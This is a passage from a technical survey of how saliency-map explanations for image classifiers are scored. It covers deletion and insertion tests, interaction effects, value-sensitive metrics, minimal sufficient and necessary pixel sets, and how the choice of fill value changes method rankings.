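The cause is redundant evidence, since either A or B is enough for the classifier. During deletion, the probability falls only once both are removed, so the deletion score depends on the position of whichever comes later, which is fourth in ACDB and third in CABD. During insertion, the probability rises as soon as either appears, so only the earlier position counts. Insertion therefore does not penalise ACDB for ranking B last, because A is first.

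The disagreement reverses if the classifier returns 0.9 only when patches A and B are both visible. It disappears if each visible patch adds 0.4 to a starting value of 0.1.

| Classifier | Deletion, ACDB | Deletion, CABD | Insertion, ACDB | Insertion, CABD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Both are needed | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Each adds 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

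Hama and colleagues prove the general result behind the last row. If every pixel contributes a fixed amount whatever else is visible, deletion and insertion measure the same thing. Otherwise the outcome depends on interactions, and they give an exact formula for the sum of the recorded outputs when we change $n$ pixels one at a time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} f_k = \sum_{u} \big(n - \lceil u \rceil + 1\big)\,\Delta_u$$

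Here $f_k$ is the output after $k$ changes, and $u$ runs over all sets of pixels, including the empty set. For the empty set, $\Delta_u$ is the starting output. For a single pixel, it is the effect of changing that pixel alone. For a larger set, it is the part of the joint effect not already included in the terms for its smaller subsets. $\lceil u \rceil$ is the position in the order of the last member of $u$, which matters because an interaction affects the output only once all its members have changed.

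In the four-patch picture with redundant evidence, removing A or B alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 0.8. If the later of the two is removed at step $m$, the five outputs sum to $5 \times 0.9 - 0.8\,(5-m)$. For the order ABCD, $m$ is 2 and the sum is 2.1, so the deletion score is $2.1/5 = 0.42$.

#### Correct values can lose

Because of interactions, a map can also be correct by its own definition of importance and still miss the best score. The Shapley value of a feature, which KernelSHAP estimates, is its average contribution over all orders of adding the features. Hama and colleagues construct a case with three features that raise the output by 3, 2 and 1 when added alone, where the first two partly overlap. If the overlap reduces their combined effect by 1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Adding the features in that order to an output of 0 gives 0,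 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which add up to 11. Swapping the last two gives 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, which add up to 11.5, a higher score even though the Shapley values are correct.

#### A comparison with random orders

For the four patches with redundant evidence, random pixel orders average 0.63 on both tests. ACDB is therefore worse than chance on deletion and better than chance on insertion, and CABD is the reverse. Hama and colleagues prove that the two averages for random orders are always equal if both tests use the same fill, whatever the interactions. With real networks, *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) found that removing the most important pixels first gave qualitatively different results from removing the least important first. The two agreed only after a comparison with noisy maps.

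#### Sharp and spread-out maps

How sharp or spread out a map is affects which test it does well on. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) computed maps on grids of different sizes for 1,000 ImageNet images and found that finer grids, which give sharper maps, improved deletion, while coarser grids improved insertion. It attributes RISE's strong insertion scores to how spread out RISE's maps are. We should therefore be careful about treating a better insertion score as evidence that a method is better at finding sufficient pixels, since a coarser grid can also improve the score.

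The same paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real picture, whereas insertion starts from an image far from it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because both tests cover the whole range from picture to fill. It still has some force, because a good map makes the probability fall early in deletion, when most of the picture is intact, and rise early in insertion, when most of the image is fill.

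Xuan and colleagues combine the two scores by reporting insertion minus deletion as an "overall" score, and Walker and colleagues propose a similar difference. For the four patches, insertion minus deletion is 0.32 for ABCD and 0 for both ACDB and CABD, so it identifies the best order but doesn't show that the other two fail in different ways. A report should give both scores and the fill used for each. Petsiuk and colleagues used black for deletion and blur for insertion, so a disagreement between their scores may come from the fill as well as from the pixel order.

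### Choosing a score by purpose

Wang and colleagues were, by their own account, the first to describe saliency maps in terms of both necessity and sufficiency. Their comparison on VGG16, in which DeepLIFT did relatively well on necessity and Grad-CAM on sufficiency, used a variant of the two scores. For necessity they compute

$$N = \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{m=0}^{M}\max\{R_m - y_b,\ 0\}$$

where $R_m$ is the output after removing the top $m$ pixels and $y_b$ is the output for an image of pure fill. Lower is better. The sufficiency score adds pixels to the fill instead, and higher is better.

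The important difference is that $M$ counts only pixels with positive saliency, so the curve stops earlier for a map that marks fewer pixels. As a result, a map can score better by marking pixels that the classifier ignores. In the four-patch picture with redundant evidence, a map that marks only A and B gives values of 0.8, 0.8 and 0, and a necessity score of 0.53. A map that also assigns a little positive saliency to C and D, which the classifier ignores, gives values of 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, and a better, lower score of 0.32. The extra patches also improve the sufficiency score by adding two more high values to the average. Differences between methods in this study may therefore partly reflect how many pixels each method marks as positive.

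Wang and colleagues use the example of a stop sign and its pole to advise choosing a score according to which error matters most. The advice is sensible, but it has the same weaknesses as the scores. We cannot tell from a single test on one picture how often the classifier would miss a sign without a pole.

They also suggest applying the best-scoring method on each criterion to the same picture. For a photograph of an English springer, they conclude that the dog's body is necessary for the label and its head is sufficient. Taken literally, these claims are hard to reconcile, because if the head is sufficient, removing the body should leave the label unchanged unless the remaining background counts against it. Comparing the two maps is a good way to find such a hypothesis, which we can then test by removing the body and running the classifier again.

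### What a pixel order leaves out

Deletion and insertion use the saliency values only to sort the pixels. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two maps with values 1, 2, 3 and 1, 1.1, 100. The third feature is slightly more important than the others in the first map and overwhelmingly more important in the second, but both maps have the same order and therefore the same scores.

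Gomez and colleagues demonstrated this with a real saliency map of a bird. They stretched its values without changing the pixel order, so that the highlighted area shrank from a broad region to a small spot. The four versions look very different but have identical deletion and insertion scores. A good score therefore does not show whether an overlay's colours give the right impression of how much each region matters.

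Several teams have proposed scores that take the values into account.

#### Correlation with the change in output

Gomez and colleagues record how much the class probability changes at each step and correlate these changes with the saliency of the pixels deleted or inserted at that step. They call the results Deletion Correlation and Insertion Correlation. They also define Sparsity as a map's highest saliency divided by its average saliency, after rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1. Sparsity measures how concentrated the map is and does not involve the classifier.

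For a ResNet50 trained on bird photographs, part of their results are as follows.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion Correlation | Insertion Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 0.16 | 0.35 | -0.12 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0161 | 0.21 | 0.35 | -0.07 |
| RISE | 0.0279 | 0.18 | 0.57 | -0.11 |
| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | 0.27 | 0.32 | -0.05 |

Score-CAM weights each feature map by the class score the network returns when given only the regions that map highlights. Of these four methods, Grad-CAM++ is best on deletion, Score-CAM on insertion and RISE on Deletion Correlation.

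Gomez and colleagues conclude from the low Insertion Correlations that the saliency values reflect the effect on the class score no better than random values would. Redundancy may be part of the reason. In the four-patch picture, a map that gives A and B 0.4 each and C and D 0.1 each fairly describes the classifier. During insertion, A raises the probability by 0.8 and B then adds nothing, so the correlation is only 0.58. The correlation depends on each pixel's effect at one point in one sequence, and a map can't match those effects for pixels that duplicate each other.

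#### Proportionality

Wang and colleagues test the values by comparing equal shares of saliency. Starting from the top of the pixel order, they remove pixels until these account for a share $k$ of the total positive saliency. Starting from the bottom, they remove pixels until these add up to the same share. If the values are proportional to importance, both removals should leave the same output:

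$$N^k = \big|R_{n_1}(\text{top first}) - R_{n_2}(\text{bottom first})\big|$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of pixels removed. They average this difference over all shares from 0 to 1, divide by the original output, and apply a penalty if removing every positive pixel fails to bring the output down to its value for pure fill. The best possible result is 0. A matching score for sufficiency adds the pixels to the fill instead.

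Suppose a model returns $3x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4$ and all four input features are 1. A map with the values 3, 1, 1, 1 puts half its saliency on the first feature and half on the other three. Removing either half lowers the output from 6 to 3, so the difference is 0. A map with four almost equal values in the same order has the same deletion score, but half its saliency is on the first two features and half on the last two. Removing the first two leaves an output of 2 and removing the last two leaves 4, so the difference is 2.

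On the ImageNet pictures, Integrated Gradients was slightly more proportional for necessity, as were ordinary gradients and SmoothGrad after multiplication by the pixel values. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network by fixed rules, were slightly more proportional for sufficiency. Grad-CAM had the best order for sufficiency but poor proportionality. Wang and colleagues are not surprised, because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse map, which does not make each pixel's value proportional to its effect.

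Proportionality cannot replace a test of the order. Suppose a map for the four-patch picture marks only C and D, with equal values. Removing either or both leaves the output at 0.9, so the difference is 0 for every share, and the penalty, which multiplies that difference, has no effect. The map gets a perfect score although the classifier ignores both patches. Wang and colleagues present proportionality as a refinement of the ordering scores, and it should be used only as one.

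#### Soundness and completeness

Li and colleagues separate two kinds of error in saliency maps. A map is less sound if it assigns saliency to pixels the classifier does not use, and less complete if it misses pixels the classifier does use.

Soundness is measured by adding pixels in order of saliency until the classifier reaches a chosen accuracy over a set of images. If a batch of pixels doesn't raise the accuracy by a minimum amount, its saliency is counted as misplaced. Soundness is the share of the added saliency that isn't misplaced. Completeness is compared by removing all pixels whose saliency exceeds a fixed value and measuring how far the accuracy falls. Deletion instead removes a fixed share of the pixels, such as the top 20%.

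Li and colleagues then altered the saliency maps of existing methods, adding saliency in one version and removing it in the other, with little change to the pixel order. On VGG16 and ImageNet, the deletion curves for the two versions overlapped, while the new measures distinguished them. This shows that the measures respond to saliency values, but not that they score redundant evidence correctly, because a batch that repeats what is already visible may not raise the accuracy even if the classifier uses it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some features contribute more in combination with others, and they add pixels in batches to reduce the resulting bias.

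#### Matching the curve to the saliency

Walker and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every value in a map doesn't change its deletion or insertion score. Their alternative is Magnitude Aligned Scoring. At each step of the test, it compares the class probability, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the share of the total saliency in the pixels added so far. It subtracts the average gap between the two from the insertion score and adds it to the deletion score.

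For a picture of a warplane, a variant of Integrated Gradients had an insertion score of 0.992 and Guided Backpropagation had 0.975. Subtracting their gaps of 0.183 and 0.067 gave final scores of 0.809 and 0.908, which reversed the order of the two methods. Walker and colleagues consider this a correction because the map from Guided Backpropagation is sharper and less noisy. But a clean map is not necessarily faithful, and Wang and colleagues hesitated to recommend Guided Backpropagation because earlier work had found that it did badly on a basic check of whether a map depends on the model. The appearance of its maps is therefore not enough to justify ranking it higher.

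### Dividing by the size of the map

Xuan and colleagues use the saliency values directly and also take account of how much of the picture a map covers. They rescale the map to values between 0 and 1 and multiply the picture by it, so that a pixel with a saliency of 0.5 keeps half its brightness. Their two scores are

$$N_{\text{score}} = \frac{p_c(I) - p_c\big(I \odot (1-\text{map})\big)}{p_c(I)\times \text{size}}, \qquad S_{\text{score}} = \frac{p_c(I \odot \text{map})}{p_c(I)\times \text{size}}$$

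where $I$ is the picture and size is the share of pixels whose saliency is not zero. Higher is better for both. The first measures the relative drop in probability when we remove the marked region, and the second measures how much of the probability survives when we keep only that region.

Without the division, a map that marks the entire picture would get a perfect score on both measures, because removing everything destroys the evidence and keeping everything preserves it. Dividing by size makes each score an effect per unit of area. The scores for the four-patch picture with redundant evidence, using maps that mark whole patches with a value of 1, are as follows.

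| Marked patches | $N_{\text{score}}$ | $S_{\text{score}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.0 |
| A and B | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The necessity score is best for A and B together, since removing only one of them has no effect. The sufficiency score is best for A alone, because B takes up space and adds nothing. No single map is best on both scores, whereas the order ABCD was best on both deletion and insertion.

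Dividing by the map's area can also favour maps that are much too small. A map that covers half the picture scores 2 on necessity if removing it brings the probability down to zero, while a map that covers 1% scores 5 if removing it lowers the probability by only 5%. A tiny map can also score well on sufficiency even if it preserves almost nothing, because the formula does not subtract the probability that the classifier gives to a black image.

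The definition of size causes a further problem because a pixel with a saliency of 0.001 counts as much as one with a saliency of 1. If a map covers a quarter of the picture, adding a tiny saliency to the remaining pixels raises its size from 0.25 to 1 and reduces both scores to about a quarter of their previous values, although the altered pictures hardly change. Grad-CAM produces exact zeros when it discards negative values, but RISE rarely does, because it averages thousands of smooth masks. The scores can therefore differ between these methods for a reason that has little to do with what the classifier used.

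Xuan and colleagues report that their method, also called SUNY, beat most of seven others on these scores for VGG16 and bird photographs. The comparison is not neutral, because SUNY builds its maps from the same two fractions without the division by size. A fairer comparison would keep the same share of pixels from every map, such as the top 10%, and report the drop in probability and the surviving probability without dividing by anything.

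## Scoring by the smallest sufficient and necessary pixel sets

Some researchers look for a small set of pixels that is enough to reproduce the original label, and they prefer the explanation method whose map leads to the smaller set. The definitions come from the theory of actual causality. Anyone can check such a set with one more run of the classifier, whereas deletion and insertion average over a series of altered pictures.

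### What caused a single event

Pearl's probabilities average over many contexts, whereas actual causality, which Joseph Halpern developed with Pearl, concerns one event that has already happened. The simplest test of a cause is whether the event would not have happened without it. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) repeats a well-known case that this test gets wrong. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. The bottle would still have broken without her throw, because Billy's rock would have hit it.

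Halpern's 2015 definition handles such cases by holding some facts at their actual values. Something is then a cause if changing it alone prevents the outcome (*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, 2026). Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. A cause must also be minimal, so it cannot include anything irrelevant.

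Pixels are simpler if covering one does not change another, since there is then nothing to hold fixed and the "but for" test is enough. Chockler and Halpern assume this for convenience but say it is generally untrue, because pixels that show a cat's ear make an eye nearby likely. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, defend the assumption because covering the ear does not change the eye's pixels. They are right about the experiment, but the correlation still matters, because a cat with one ear blanked out may be unlike anything in the training data.

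### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler) defines three kinds of pixel set. As before, $x_S$ keeps only the pixels in $S$, and $P$ is the set of all pixels. Let $\text{top}(\cdot)$ be the class with the highest probability.

- $S$ is sufficient if $\text{top}(x_S) = \text{top}(x)$ and no smaller set inside $S$ also achieves this.
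- $S$ is necessary if $\text{top}(x_{P\setminus S}) \neq \text{top}(x)$ and no smaller set inside $S$ also achieves this.
- $S$ is complete if it meets both conditions and no smaller set inside $S$ meets both.

In the picture with four patches, the label survives when the classifier returns 0.9 and changes when it returns 0.1.

| Classifier | Sufficient sets | Necessary sets | Complete set |
|---|---|---|---|
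| A or B is enough | {A}, {B} | {A, B} | {A, B} |
| Both are needed | {A, B} | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |

A sufficient set need not be the smallest in the picture, because the definition only rules out smaller sufficient sets within that set. One picture may have a sufficient set of 50 pixels, and another picture may have one of 5,000. If the classifier already gives the label to an image that is all fill, the sufficient set is empty for every explanation method.

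### The dispute over Halpern's definition

Halpern also defines an explanation, as opposed to a cause, with a sufficiency clause and a necessity clause. Mothilal and colleagues took their necessity and sufficiency scores from this definition. Chockler and Halpern object that Mothilal's group changed the definition in three ways.

The main change concerns necessity. Mothilal and colleagues require some part of the explanation to be an actual cause by itself, while Halpern requires only that some part belong to an actual cause, which may include features outside the explanation. Suppose there are three voters, A, B and C, one vote is enough to elect a candidate, and A and C both vote for her. Neither vote passes the "but for" test alone, but the pair does. Under Halpern's definition, A's vote explains the victory because it guarantees the result and belongs to that pair. Chockler and Halpern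 argue that under Mothilal and colleagues' stricter rule, only the votes of all three would count as an explanation. Similarly, a cat's ears and nose might be enough for the label "cat", and so might its tail and hind paws, but the stricter rule accepts only all of these features together.

The second change makes it easier for a feature to be a cause. Mothilal and colleagues let the other features take any values during the test, while Halpern holds them at their actual values. In their example, a classifier returns 1 if $0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ is at least 0.5. If all three features are 1, removing $x_2$ leaves 0.5 and the output stays at 1, so $x_2$ alone is not a cause under Halpern's definition. Mothilal and colleagues count it as a cause because removing it would change the output if $x_3$ were 0.

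This weakens the voting example. Under the looser test, A's vote is a cause because it would decide the election if nobody else voted, so the definition of Mothilal and colleagues accepts it as an explanation. The example is an objection to their definition only if they use the "but for" test, as they mostly do in practice.

The third change is that they treat every possible image as a context, whereas Halpern lets the user restrict the contexts. Chockler and Halpern show why the restriction matters with a brain tumour classifier. Nearly all scans from the general population show no tumour, so a single pixel can seem to explain the answer "no tumour". They would restrict the contexts to scans of patients whom doctors suspected of having a tumour.

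Chockler and Halpern are right about what Halpern's definition requires. But they also prove that, for independent pixels, its necessity clause follows from the other conditions as long as some change to the picture can change the label. An explanation in Halpern's sense is then a minimal sufficient set, and removing it may not change the label. If either patch A or patch B is enough for the label, {A} is an explanation even though the classifier would give the same label without it. The "but for" version of the stricter rule requires {A, B}, which is also the complete set. A claim about necessity therefore requires complete or necessary sets, even when a paper calls its sufficient sets "causal explanations".

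### How the greedy algorithm finds a set

Kelly and Chockler start from a pixel order, which can come from any saliency map.

1. Record the picture's label and its probability, which they call the model's confidence.
2. Prepare two images, one that is all fill and one that is the original picture.
3. Take the next pixel in the order, reveal it in the first image and mask it in the second.
4. When the first image regains the original label, the pixels revealed so far are the sufficient set.
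5. Continue until the first image has the label with at least a chosen fraction $\delta$ of the original confidence and the second image has a different label. The pixels revealed so far are the complete set.
6. If the confidence still differs from the original, add more pixels until the two match to four decimal places. The result is a "1-complete" set.

Steps 3 to 5 use the same images as insertion and deletion with this fill. The size of the sufficient set is the point on the insertion curve where the label first becomes the top prediction, and the rest of the curve does not affect it. For the four patches, when either A or B is enough, the sizes are as follows.

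| Pixel order | Sufficient set | Complete set |
|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 1 patch | 2 patches |
| ACDB | 1 patch | 4 patches |
| CABD | 2 patches | 3 patches |

The first column gives the same ranking of the orders as insertion, and the second gives the same ranking as deletion. With the order CABD, the algorithm returns {C, A}, although C is useless. A poor map is therefore penalized by a set that is larger than necessary.

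#### Why exact answers are out of reach

We can show that a set is not minimal by finding one smaller set inside it that also works, but showing that it is minimal may require ruling out every smaller set, and 2,000 pixels have $2^{2000}$ subsets. Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a given set is sufficient, necessary or complete in their sense is co-NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers are easy to verify. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of pixels.

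The greedy algorithm avoids this search, but the quality of its answer depends on the pixel order. ReX, a tool from the same research group, produces its own order. According to Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, it divides the picture into four random rectangles and runs the classifier with different combinations of them masked. A rectangle that is enough alone to keep the label gets a responsibility of 1, and if two are needed together, each gets one half. ReX then subdivides the rectangles in the smallest combination that keeps the label, and stops when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels. It repeats this from 20 random starting divisions and adds up the results for each pixel, which takes about six seconds per picture in total.

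### When more of the picture changes the label

Image classifiers are not monotonic, meaning that revealing more of an image can change the label. This makes it harder to check that a sufficient pixel set is minimal. With a monotonic classifier, we would only need to test removing each pixel on its own. If none of those removals left a sufficient set, no smaller subset would be sufficient either.

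Kelly and Chockler demonstrate this with a photograph that ResNet50 labels "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46 when given the full image. A small set of its pixels is sufficient for that label, but adding a few more pixels from the photograph (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text) changes the label to "adolescent newt".

The sufficient set therefore supports only the claim that its pixels are enough when fill covers the rest of the picture, not when some of the surrounding pixels are visible. Kelly and Chockler also define a set that must work under every partial masking of the picture, but their algorithm checks only the two images at each step.

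Necessary and sufficient sets can also have no pixels in common. This can't happen with a monotonic classifier, because masking the necessary set would then leave the whole sufficient set visible, and the label would have to both change and stay the same. With a real classifier, the surrounding pixels can change the label even when a sufficient set is visible, so the good sufficient pixels found by one method may not overlap with the good necessary pixels found by another.

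### Several sufficient sets in one picture

In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) searched each picture for up to ten sufficient sets that did not overlap. For ResNet50, they found at least two such sets in 92% of 3,923 ImageNet pictures. When each set also had to keep at least 90% of the original confidence, the figure fell to 48%. Redundant evidence is common under both criteria, but the share of pictures that have it depends heavily on what counts as sufficient.

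The extra sets can expose errors. In a photograph that ResNet50 labels "racket", two of the sets include part of the tennis racket and have a confidence of about 0.23. A third shows part of the player's shorts and has a confidence of 0.25. A method that returns only one set could easily miss the one with the shorts.

In theory, the number of sets can be enormous. If a classifier checks whether at least half of the pixels are green, any half of the pixels in an all-green picture is a sufficient set.

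A ranking by the size of the first sufficient set does not account for any other sufficient sets. ABCD and ACDB both reach a sufficient set after one patch, but only ABCD puts the second piece of evidence near the top. Complete sets distinguish the two orders because the algorithm must also mask the second piece. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses both kinds of set from ReX on medical images, and notes that complete sets are generally larger and contain more information.

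### Comparing methods by set size

Kelly and Chockler compared ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM on three networks (ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin-T) and three photograph collections (ImageNet, Pascal VOC and ECSSD). They used each method's map to order the pixels for their algorithm.

| Method | Average sufficient set | Average 1-complete set |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 2,173 pixels (about 4% of the image) | about 53% of the image |
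| LIME | 7,036 pixels (about 14%) | about 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 2,561 pixels on ResNet50, 30,465 on Swin-T | about 59% |

Grad-CAM's figure for ResNet50 is not directly comparable with the averages for ReX and LIME, because those cover all three networks and ResNet50 generally needs the fewest pixels. Grad-CAM's result on Swin-T is poor, at about 61% of the image. This may be partly because Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, while Swin-T is a transformer, a type of network that processes a picture as patches.

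The large differences almost disappear for 1-complete sets, where ReX and Grad-CAM differ by about 3,000 pixels and the standard deviations are between 14,000 and 15,500 pixels. ReX is much better at finding a few pixels that bring back the label, but hardly better at finding pixels that restore the classifier's full output.

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues made a larger comparison, with up to nine methods, three networks and four image collections. The table shows some of their ImageNet results. They divide the insertion and deletion scores by the class probability for the original picture, so insertion can exceed 1. GradientSHAP is a gradient-based method related to Integrated Gradients, and ViT is another transformer.

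| Method | Sufficient set, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, ResNet50 | Sufficient set, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.41 | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 0.37 | 33.6% |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 0.65 | 0.10 | 38.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 0.53 | 0.18 | 47.1% |

On ResNet50, set size and insertion rank these six methods identically, as we would expect if size is one point on the insertion curve. Deletion ranks them very differently, with GradientSHAP first and Grad-CAM last.

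Chockler, Kelly and colleagues conclude that deletion is a poor measure of quality. On their example photograph of starfish, ReX has an insertion score of 0.97 but a deletion score of 0.32. The picture contains four separate sufficient sets, and the probability stays high until the algorithm has deleted most of them. A bison photograph with only one area of interest has a deletion score of 0.1.

This is a good reason not to compare deletion scores between pictures, but a weaker reason to ignore them when comparing methods, because every method is tested on the same starfish. Marking all the copies also doesn't worsen a map's deletion score, since ABCD had the best possible score for the four patches.

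### What a ranking by size rewards

ReX comes first in both comparisons, and its developers designed the measure. They applied the same algorithm to every map, so the comparison is consistent, but it favours ReX for the same reason that deletion may favour RISE. ReX builds its map by masking parts of the picture and concentrating on the smallest combination of parts that keeps the label. The measure masks the picture with the same fill and counts the pixels needed to keep the label. ReX's advantage shows that it does this task well, but not necessarily that it describes how the classifier handles the whole picture.

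Scoring by size also favors sets that barely keep the label. ResNet50 labels one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but the sufficient set that Kelly and Chockler found has a confidence of only 0.04. With 1,000 classes, 0.04 can still be the highest probability if the rest is spread thinly over the other classes. The complete set for the same photograph has a confidence of 0.757, and masking it changes the label to "toilet seat". To bring the confidence back down to 0.6, the algorithm had to include 82% of the image. The added pixels lowered the confidence even though the classifier labels them "washbasin" on their own.

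Other definitions require preserving more than the top label. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) looks for minimal sets of superpixels that keep at least 90% of the original score when the rest of the image is blurred. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) search for a compact mask that keeps the chosen output close to its original value, and fill the area outside the mask with blurred and distorted copies of the image.

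Chockler, Kelly and Kroening object to score thresholds because a pixel set can meet the threshold while another class has a higher probability. They tested SAG, an earlier tool that uses such a threshold, on ImageNet. The original label ranked first for 94% of SAG's sets when the threshold was 90% of the original confidence, but for only 2% when it was 0.01, so the objection is much stronger for low thresholds. To avoid this problem, a ranking can require each set to keep the original label on top and at least 90% of its original confidence.

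Small pixel sets can carry information about the class even if they mean little to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), networks trained and tested on only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture reached 92% to 95% accuracy.

Set size also depends on the network. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran ReX with the same settings on 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The average sufficient set ranged from 5% of the image for one ConvNext network to 25% for Inception-ResNet V2. A ranking should therefore compare methods on the same network.

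Kelly and colleagues point out that almost every image ReX tests is out-of-distribution, and that set size seems to indicate how well a network handles such images. They used a fill value of 0 after preprocessing, which is not necessarily black, and suggest that networks may differ in which fills they tolerate. A small set may therefore reflect both the quality of the map and the network's tolerance for that fill.

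## Choosing how to remove a pixel

Deletion scores, insertion scores and the search for small pixel sets all need a fill, the value that replaces a removed pixel. The choice of fill alone can determine which explanation method ranks first, even for a linear model with two features. Suppose the weights are 1 and 3 and the input is (5, 1), which gives an output of 5 + 3 = 8. If zero replaces a removed feature, removing the first feature lowers the output by 5 and removing the second lowers it by 3. If the dataset mean replaces it, and that mean is (4, 0), removing the first feature lowers the output by 1 and removing the second lowers it by 3.

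| Fill | First in the order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | First feature | 8, 3, 0 | 3.67 | 0, 5, 8 | 4.33 |
| Zero | Second feature | 8, 5, 0 | 4.33 | 0, 3, 8 | 3.67 |
| Mean | First feature | 8, 7, 4 | 6.33 | 4, 5, 8 | 5.67 |
| Mean | Second feature | 8, 5, 4 | 5.67 | 4, 7, 8 | 6.33 |

With the zero fill, both scores are better when the first feature is ranked first, and with the mean fill, when the second feature is. Neither result is a mistake, because the fills test different causal claims. The zero fill replaces the first feature's value of 5 with 0, and the mean fill replaces it with 4. A map of plain gradients contains the weights, 1 and 3, so it gets the better scores with the mean fill, while a map that multiplies each gradient by the input contains 5 and 3, so it gets the better scores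 with the zero fill.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Back to the Baseline*. For any linear model, if removed features are set to zero, the best removal order sorts features by weight times value. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion (which covers one region at a time) all produce that order. They also state that if the fill instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, plain gradients give the lowest deletion score.

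The proof of this second result has a sign error. The noise raises a feature by 0.5 on average, which raises the output whenever the weight is positive, so removing the feature with the largest weight first gives the highest deletion score. In the example, the average outputs are 8, 9.5 and 10 if the second feature is removed first, and 8, 8.5 and 10 if the first feature is removed first. The best order therefore starts with the smallest weight, which is the reverse of the gradient order. The best order still depends on how features are removed, because it follows from the weights alone with this noise and from weight times value with a zero fill.

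### How much rankings change on real networks

Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 explanation methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet pictures and 11 fills. Five fills were single colours: zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean or median colour, and the picture's average colour. The other six were two kinds of noise, two ways of shuffling pixels (across the whole picture or within a small area), and two ways of scrambling the picture's frequency components. The deletion ranking changed greatly between fills, while the insertion ranking was much steadier. In tests of a vision transformer with nine fills, the deletion ranking was just as unreliable as on ResNet50, and the insertion ranking was somewhat less steady.

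In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) tested 40 set-ups, combining five ways of filling in removed pixels, four superpixel sizes and two versions of ResNet50. On 100 ImageNet pictures, removing the most important superpixels first gave 17 different rankings of the same methods, and removing the least important first gave 23. With so few pictures, sampling error alone may explain some of the differences. Still, Blücher and colleagues warn that someone could search for a set-up in which their preferred method ranks first.

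They also measured which choices matter most by removing random superpixels and recording how much the average class probability varied with each choice. The typical spread was 0.188 for the fill, 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the superpixels' shape.

A change of fill does not always reorder the methods. On a ConvNeXt network, Møller and colleagues compared three methods by insertion minus deletion.

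| Fill | Their own method | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, although RISE's lead over Integrated Gradients shrinks from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur. Two methods with closer scores under noise could easily have switched ranks. Møller and colleagues' own method leads throughout, but that is weaker evidence of stability because they trained it against all three kinds of fill.

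### Removing evidence without making strange images

A good fill removes the evidence in the covered pixels and leaves an image that the classifier can handle normally. These aims conflict. Filling the pixels with their original values keeps the image natural but removes no evidence, while solid black removes the evidence but makes the image unnatural.

Replacement colours that blend in with the image tend to hide less from the classifier. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring superpixels and finds that giving each superpixel its own mean colour hides less than using one colour for all. The difference grows as the superpixels get smaller, because a small patch is already nearly uniform. The snowy mosaic that still looks like snow is an example.

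Picard and colleagues measured both aims on ResNet50. They measured removal by how far the raw class scores fell as the fill covered more of the picture. They measured strangeness by the distance between the network's internal representation of each altered picture and that of the nearest training picture. None of the usual fills did well on both. The more effectively a fill removed information, the sooner the images became out-of-distribution.

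#### Why a steady insertion ranking may mislead

The same measurements give reason to doubt the steady insertion rankings. Insertion starts from an image of pure fill, and on average 80% of its score came from out-of-distribution images. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion therefore favours whichever map restores a familiar image in the fewest steps. That would keep the rankings similar across many fills, even if the winning map did not mark the pixels the classifier used. It would also fit the earlier finding that coarse maps do well on insertion, since they reveal whole patches of the photograph at once.

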